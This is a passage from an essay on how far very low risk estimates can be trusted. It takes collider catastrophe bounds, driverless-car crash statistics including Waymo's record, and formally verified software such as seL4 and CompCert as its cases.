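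Two groups did this for strangelets. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside new stars, and if they were dangerous, astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The two groups' bounds, for ten years of RHIC, were:

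| Bound | Probability of catastrophe | Probability × 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 deaths |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 deaths |
| Jaffe and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 deaths |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 deaths |

The spread comes from assumptions about how strangelets form, move and interact, which nobody can test because nobody has seen a strangelet. Dar and colleagues concluded "beyond reasonable doubt" that RHIC was safe, but admitted that someone could always invent a hypothesis to defeat the argument. For example, if strangelets stopped growing just before reaching the mass of the Earth, every star could contain one and astronomers would hardly notice.

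Black holes needed a different argument. CERN's first safety study of the LHC, in 2003, relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that small black holes evaporate almost at once. Nobody has observed this, and theorists had already proposed using colliders to test it. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a three-part argument. First, several theories imply that the black holes would evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies and done visible damage. Third, if they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime, or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole,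 and astronomers observe that they survive for a very long time.

In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) points out that the last layer of the safety argument relied on eight particular white dwarfs. He also notes that CERN presented its 2008 review as building on the 2003 study, although the review had replaced that study's main argument. A CERN committee then described the result as "proof". Giddings and Mangano had been more careful, writing that there was no significant risk and not publishing a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), however, Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

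### How acceptable risk was set

Physicists at Los Alamos had faced a similar question in the 1940s, when they considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They found convincing physical reasons why it would not. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, had been prepared to stop if the chance was more than three in a million, and that the calculations had come out slightly lower. Kent found no such calculation in the Los Alamos report. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up.

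Kent objected that physicists had again decided what risk was acceptable, this time for RHIC, without explaining how. In the first version of their review, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues described bounds of roughly one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that their main bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the true risk equalled that bound, one disaster would be expected in that time, and the Earth's chance of surviving would be only 37%. The Moon calculation also set its bound at the level where one disaster would be expected. A 95% confidence bound would be three times higher.

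After Kent's criticisms, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the reassuring language, improved their bounds by a factor of ten, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) records that the revised version also conceded that strangelets with certain unlucky properties would invalidate all the observational bounds. Jaffe and colleagues still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent believed that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

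He argued that a risk should be multiplied by the number of people it could kill, as in the last column of the table. The government would not have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a bound that allowed for 120 expected deaths was not reassuring by itself. He took a stricter limit from British radiation rules, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than five people, so a consistent limit for killing everyone would be around 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowered the limit to 10⁻²².

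Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Risk analysts routinely do such calculations, but whether to weight deaths by probability is a moral question, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson discusses in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005). Kent's argument assumes only that killing six billion people is at least six billion times as bad as killing one. Others at the laboratories proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. For example, an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of old age.

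Kent stressed that a bound is not an estimate. All the observations are consistent with a risk of zero, and the main bound allows at most 120 expected deaths. But if the right limit is anywhere near 10⁻¹⁵ per year, most of the published bounds were far too weak to establish safety on their own. The case for RHIC's safety then depended on the theoretical arguments and how likely they were to be wrong.

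### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this doubt into a formula. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose a safety report gives a probability of 10⁻⁹. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it has, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster:

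10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The reader's probability is about 1,000 times the report's, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of an error in the report's argument. The same arithmetic applies to the airliner on which one exploding engine could cut all three hydraulic systems. Lowering the report's estimate from 10⁻⁹ to Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would not help, because the reader's probability would still be 10⁻⁶.

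Ord and colleagues divide argument errors into three kinds. The theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats it. The model can leave something out. American physicists overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, and their 1954 Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. The calculation can also be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. A formal proof, or a computer check of each step, could nearly eliminate calculation errors, but it would still assume that the theory and the model are correct.

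Retraction rates offer one estimate of how often published arguments are seriously flawed. A statistical study of medical journals suggested that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than 100,000 times the bound they calculated.

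The safety case for RHIC did contain a flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, since people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this by considering when planets formed. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below 10⁻¹² per year. By then RHIC had been running for five years. Kent also made an error in his paper, doubling the most cautious of the Jaffe bounds when he copied it, and did not correct it until 2015.

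### Replies

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Mathematics allows an unusually clear test of this, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes such a check of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite it in a form a computer could check. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more substantial.

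The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A proof published by the mathematician John Walter in 1986 relied on a false claim. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the group PSL₂(49) as the counterexample. Repairing the proof required a new theorem. The published proof had been unsound for 40 years, although the classification itself was correct.

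This supports the view that experts' conclusions often hold despite mistakes in their arguments, but it doesn't show how often. Even if each of the 34 problems counted as a separate test and none overturned the classification, the rule for clean runs would only support an upper bound of about 8% on the chance that such a problem would overturn it. Physicists' theories can also fail in ways that a mathematical proof can't. The flaw Tegmark and Bostrom found is closer to the collider case, and the conclusion held there too.

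The formula already allows for true conclusions, through the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. The difficulty is that this number has a large effect on the answer and nobody knows how to estimate it. With a claimed probability of 10⁻⁹, the possibilities include:

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
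| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁹ |

A defender of the LHC can say that the background probability of disaster is tiny, because most experiments have no plausible way of destroying the world and a mistake in a safety report doesn't create one. Ord and colleagues accept this argument for dropping a pencil, since not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, but they are less willing to accept it for the LHC. They suppose, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being unsound. The probability of disaster if the argument is unsound would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

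Whether that is too bold depends on what "the argument" includes. If only the cosmic-ray argument fails, there are still theoretical reasons to doubt that strangelets exist, and 0.15% looks much too high. If we assume that everything physicists believe about strangelets and black holes is wrong, any number is hard to defend, including a high one.

Independent arguments are the most useful reply, because they reduce the chance that every argument is unsound. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. The overall probability in the earlier example then falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The three layers of Giddings and Mangano's argument therefore give more assurance than a longer version of any one of them would.

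But independence is as hard to establish for arguments as for separately written programs. Kent notes that the bounds from observation rely on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both kinds of evidence. With a one-in-10,000 chance that a single misunderstanding invalidated both arguments, the risk estimate would rise again, to about 10⁻⁷.

Ord and colleagues could also be wrong, so their formula applies to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that readers should accept the report's 10⁻⁹, and a 10% chance that 10⁻⁶ is right, the average is still about 10⁻⁷. Their method casts doubt on very low probabilities when the theory behind them is uncertain, but it doesn't rule them all out. Lottery organisers, for example, can rely on a chance of winning below one in a million because they know exactly how the draw works.

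### Whether an uncheckable estimate is evidence

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called questions like these trans-scientific. They are questions about facts that scientists can state but can't answer. To find out directly whether a low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, scientists would need eight billion mice. To observe a reactor accident with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per year, they might have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Engineers can say what will happen if all of a reactor's safety rods fail at once, but qualified experts disagree about whether that will ever happen, which is a trans-scientific question.

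A reply in the journal *Minerva* to Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with those it can't answer yet. Questions about reactor accidents belong largely to the second group. In a later essay, *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg expected operating experience to test the reactor estimates eventually. Years of safe running can't test the estimate for a collider in the same way, because a catastrophe would leave no one to record it.

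In most other industries, records of safe operation are too short to confirm very low estimates. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) looked instead at whether different analysts reach the same answer. In several exercises, teams received the same information about a plant and estimated the likelihood of the same accident, such as a gas release that killed civilians. Their answers often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by a factor of a million. At most one of two such answers can be close to the truth, so they rejected the claim that these assessments are generally accurate enough to compare with a target.

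The teams could choose their own methods, and a stricter procedure might have brought their answers closer together. Agreement would still not have shown that the answers were right, as the reviewers of the 1975 reactor study recognised when they found its error bounds too narrow.

Rae and colleagues think quantitative assessment probably makes systems safer, though they found no good evidence that it does. George Apostolakis, one of its leading defenders, argued in 2004 that calculating a total risk figure helps engineers rank dangers, combine knowledge from different fields and see where they need more research, though he didn't defend the figure itself. Rae, McDermid and Alexander (2012) reply in *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* that the benefit may come from looking systematically for dangers, not from the numbers. Miller, a safety consultant, goes further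 in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, arguing that predicted risks distort people's judgement and take effort away from well-reasoned arguments.

Such estimates still deserve some weight. Someone had to decide whether to switch on the LHC, and refusing to estimate the risk would not have avoided the decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk, makes this point about all unavoidable choices. The available probabilities are often imprecise and disputed, but there is nothing better to use. Much of the reasoning behind an estimate can also be checked, even when the result can't. Astronomers can measure cosmic rays and the ages of white dwarfs, and other physicists can repeat the calculations.

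The estimate therefore deserves some weight, but it can't lower the probability of a disaster below the level set by possible errors in the argument. A reader with the doubts in Ord and colleagues' example should treat 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴⁰ as the same evidence. To lower that reader's probability further, the physicists would have to offer another independent argument or show that a flaw in the first would be harmless.

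### Comparing designs and granting a licence

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. An engineer comparing two versions of a cooling system can tolerate large errors if they change both estimates by the same factor, because they cancel in the ratio. If both estimated failure rates are 100 times too low, the better version still has the lower estimate. The errors may not cancel when the designs are very different. For example, a comparison between a computer and a magnetic circuit depends on how the analyst treats software mistakes, which only the computer can have.

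Licensing a system to operate requires an accurate estimate of its total risk. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system with a limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and an estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁷. If the true rate is more than 25% higher than the estimate, the system exceeds the limit. If competent teams can differ by a factor of 1,000, an estimate just below the limit is almost useless for licensing, and even one 1,000 times lower than the limit may not be enough. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell describes the result of an analysis as an input to a decision, which also depends on how much risk the decision maker will accept.

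Physicists could make some comparisons between colliders without estimating absolute probabilities. Jaffe and colleagues believed that a dangerous event, though immeasurably unlikely, was more likely at the lower energies of some earlier machines than at RHIC. That would be a good reason not to single out RHIC, but it can't show that any of the machines was safe enough, which is what the authorities had to decide.

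Weinberg thought that scientists should say where their knowledge ends, and that formal hearings between opposing experts could help with the questions beyond it. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess a risk objectively while a second team, acting as devil's advocates, tries to show that the danger is real. Kent wanted society to agree, with advice from experts who had no stake in running the machine, on an acceptable bound on the risk long before anyone built it. None of these procedures would make the probability testable, but they would prevent physicists from choosing the acceptable bound after seeing which bounds they could establish.

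## Driverless cars: road miles, formal rules and prior evidence

Cars crash often and leave records, so regulators can eventually measure how safe a self-driving car is, which they couldn't do for a machine whose failure would destroy the Earth. But they need the answer before the car carries passengers, and fatal crashes are rare even for human drivers. It is also hard to prove that the car is safe, because it recognises pedestrians and other vehicles with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote.

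### Miles without a death

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse. The rule for runs without failures gives the answer at 95% confidence, with miles in place of trials:

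n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Reported injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human injury rate.

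A car has to be much safer than a human driver to have a good chance of passing the 275-million-mile test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance and pass 5% of the time. A car 20% safer would pass 9% of the time, and one ten times safer would pass 74% of the time.

Showing a modest improvement takes far longer, because chance variation can hide it. Suppose that the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over a distance in which human drivers would average D deaths, the car would average 0.8D, and its count would typically vary by about √(0.8D). For 95% confidence, the difference has to exceed 1.645 times that variation:

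0.2D > 1.645 × √(0.8D), so D > 54.

Human drivers travel about five billion miles for every 54 deaths. Over that distance, a car that was 20% safer would pass only half the time. Raising its chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the fleet of 100. A car that was only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same chance, because the required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement.

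The death rate from human driving also changes during testing. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because vehicles got safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### Proving the driving and estimating the sensing

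Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed avoiding most of those miles. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of one death per billion hours of driving, which they took to be 1,000 times better than human drivers. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles. They doubted that simulation could replace those miles, because a new driving program might confuse human drivers by doing something odd, and a simulator that was accurate for the old program might not reproduce their reactions.

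They divided the problem into driving decisions, which they could prove things about, and sensing, which they would have to test. The first part is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into mathematics. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

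or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most. The first three terms are the distance that the car behind covers before it stops, and the last is the distance that the car in front covers.

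Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. The proof that the car behind never hits the one in front assumes that it starts with a safe gap. If the gap ever becomes too small, the car behind responds as the formula assumes, so it either restores the gap or stops in time. The same argument then applies again from that point.

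The guarantee depends on the limits in the formula. If the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe gap is 34 metres, and a car following at 29 metres could hit it. Assuming that the car in front might stop instantly would be safer, but the gap would grow to 54 metres, which is impractical in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to choose the limits.

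RSS also guarantees only that the car will not be responsible for a crash, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it. For example, RSS allows the assumption that a pedestrian at a red light will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not considered responsible for the collision. The researchers proved that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules.

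*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of the proof for motion along the road, but not for lane changes. Its software translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof. The project also used simulations to look for cases where cars moved differently from the model, since the proof would not cover those.

None of this helps if the car doesn't see the pedestrian. Mobileye's answer was to build three separate sensing systems from technologies such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), and to go with the majority. Suppose that each system misses a danger, or reports one that isn't there, with probability at most p per hour for each kind of mistake. The majority is wrong only if at least two systems make the same kind of mistake together. There are three pairs of systems and two kinds of mistake, so the probability of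 a wrong majority is at most

6cp².

The factor c is 1 if the systems fail independently, and larger if they tend to fail together. With c = 1, the target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake of each kind in 77,000 hours. Testers could support that figure for each system with about 230,000 hours of recorded driving without a failure, instead of the three billion hours needed to test the combination directly.

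The saving disappears quickly if c is large. If a second system repeats just 1% of the first one's mistakes, c is about 775, and the combined error rate is nearly 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is close to the death rate from human driving, which Mobileye wanted to cut a thousandfold, although not every sensing mistake would kill someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small because sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, which metal objects can fool. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make a camera miss things and a lidar see things that aren't there. This is a better argument for independence than anyone had for the students' anti-missile programs, but measuring c directly would again require billions of hours of driving.

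| Part of the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The car does not cause a crash if it sees correctly and others stay within the assumed limits | Proof |
| Others do stay within those limits | Judgement, ideally by a regulator |
| Each sensing system rarely makes a mistake | Tests on recorded driving |
| Two systems rarely make the same mistake together | Reasoning about how the sensors work |
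| The computers, brakes and code work as intended | Ordinary engineering evidence |

The proof therefore removes one source of failure, and the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes almost entirely from the estimates in the third and fourth rows.

### Starting from a limited belief

Engineers usually have some evidence about a car before it reaches the road, such as simulations or checks on a simple emergency system that stops the car. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with road miles, but normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify so much detail, and when the data include few or no deaths, those details can determine the answer.

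In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, and a theorem gives the least favourable prior probabilities that fit it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) presented a fuller version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, with an example using the RAND figures.

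Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Call this confidence θ, the hoped-for death rate ε (1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile) and the human rate p (1.09 × 10⁻⁸). The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is no worse than a human. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at ε, because the stated belief allows nothing worse. It puts the other 10% just above p, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the confidence is

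θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

With θ at 90%, the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. Other starting beliefs give very different answers:

| Confidence beforehand that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it matches humans |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
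| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road tests, because that belief already implies the conclusion. The method prevents the assessor from adding unjustified assumptions to the stated belief, but it can't justify the belief. Confirming with 95% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human would take about 27 billion miles without a death, so the belief has to come from something other than road tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long service, but there are few such systems for self-driving cars.

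If the car causes one death, the formula raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence bound would require about 435 million. The increase is so large because, under what is now the least favourable prior, a safe car would cause only one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not safe.

### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has driven far enough to compare some of its crash rates directly with those of human drivers. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance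 in the same places.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury, to June 2026 | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle, to March 2026 | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death, to June 2026 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exactly known. Even with three serious crashes, they are narrow enough to establish a large reduction because the difference is so big. RAND's figures of billions of miles apply to small improvements.

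Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. By June it had driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but with at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car, falling into the road and being hit by another car. Under Mobileye's RSS rules, the front car would not normally be responsible, so the crash would not count as a failure, though it would count towards deaths per mile. Even if this were the only death, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the national average for human drivers in 2013.

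There is some indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The serious-injury category also includes deaths, but a 95% reduction in the whole category doesn't establish the same reduction in deaths, because the ratio of deaths to serious injuries could differ between Waymo and human drivers.

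Waymo could not have used the crash record to support its first decision to remove the driver, because the record did not exist yet. Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether a new version is safe enough before release, and uses the crash comparison to check that judgement afterwards.

### Which human drivers

The reductions also depend on the human rate, which is harder to measure than Waymo's. Waymo has to report almost any contact to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report even crashes with injuries. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 Waymo reports in six months, but many involve very little damage. In 41% of the single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle collisions Waymo had reported by March, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour.

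Waymo therefore estimates the human crash rate from police records for the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that the police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

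The choice of location matters more. Up to March, Waymo had fairly similar injury crash rates in San Francisco (0.70 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.91). But it estimated the rates for human drivers at 7.25 and 2.42, so the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and only 62% in Los Angeles.

Critics object that the average human driver is too weak a benchmark, since the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested the effect of car age over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than cars overall and 90% fewer than cars from 2018 to 2021, so older cars explain little of the difference. The effect of distracted drivers is harder to test because nobody has a reliable count of the miles driven by sober, attentive people. But even if such drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had about 29 over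 Waymo's distance, compared with Waymo's three.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure. The study covered only 50 million miles, from 2021 to 2024, and in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. David Harkey, who heads the IIHS, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

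Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall statistics can serve as publicity and draw attention away from unusual failures. This is a fair criticism of how companies use the numbers. But it gives little reason to doubt that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same streets, because the reduction remains after every correction anyone has been able to test.

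### New software and new cities

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the strictest view, that changing one line of the planning code restarts the count because the change might have introduced a new failure. At the other extreme, an assessor who is certain that each version is at least as safe as the last can add all the miles together.

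Zhao and colleagues worked out what happens in between. In their example, an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. The assessor then has to decide about a new version:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

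In the last case the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch, because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about it. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version was 100 times safer than a human, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with good reason to hold the stronger belief about the new version as well could use it directly.

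Waymo pools miles from different versions, arguing that splitting them would leave too few for a useful comparison and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. A large fleet partly solves this problem for injuries. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the 50 million miles driven in a three-month quarter, so it would soon be clear if a new version were no better than humans. But they would have caused only about half a death at the 2013 national rate, so a quarter without a death is almost no evidence about the fatality rate of the version in use.

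A bad update could reach thousands of cars at once. The usual confidence interval assumes that crashes are independent and happen at a steady rate. That is reasonable for human drivers, who don't all start making the same mistake at once, but a shared software fault would be a common-cause failure across the fleet. Earlier miles can show that past updates went well, which is some evidence about the developer's testing, but they include no data on the next update.

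In the 2010s, companies and journalists often judged progress by disengagements, which occur when a human test driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models, like those used for debugging, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They considered the predictions useful for planning tests but not for safety decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a company can lower its disengagement rate by choosing easier roads, and that the situations test drivers catch may differ from the rare ones that kill people.

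Moving to a new city raises the same question as releasing a new version, and Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for both. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas with no significant snow. In May 2026 the company paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle roadworks. It plans to open in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Its record is good evidence of how its cars handle pedestrians and junctions, but it contains almost no information about driving in a Canadian winter, so any confidence about that will have to come from tests in snow.

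## Verified software and neural networks: what proof leaves uncertain

Waymo has to collect at least some of its miles again whenever its cars move to a new city or run new software. A proof covers every input in its scope, including those nobody has tried. Since about 2005, researchers have completed such proofs for several working programs, and other researchers have tried to break those programs. Their attempts provide some evidence of how much certainty a proof gives in practice.

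### A kernel and a compiler

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and stops programs from interfering with one another, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what a specification allows.

The team's proof connects three layers: an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should achieve, a more detailed specification that adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code. The team proved that the detailed specification permits everything the code can do, and that the abstract specification permits everything the detailed one permits. The abstract specification doesn't allow the kernel to crash, loop forever or write outside its own memory, so the code can't do any of these.

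*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying the kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Roughly nine of those person-years went into tools that later projects could reuse. Writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof effort revealed another 144.

The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the C compiler, the start-up code, about 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware were all correct. In 2013 the team removed the compiler assumption by checking the compiled program against the C code. In January 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs read protected memory on many Intel processors. The proofs described an idealised processor without this flaw, so seL4's developers had to add a defence, as the developers of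 unverified kernels did.

Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine code. Leroy proved that the machine code behaves as the C program allows, provided that the program avoids operations whose result the language leaves undefined. The proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

### Where the later bugs were

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. They used their tool Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and looked for differences in the results. In three years they found more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

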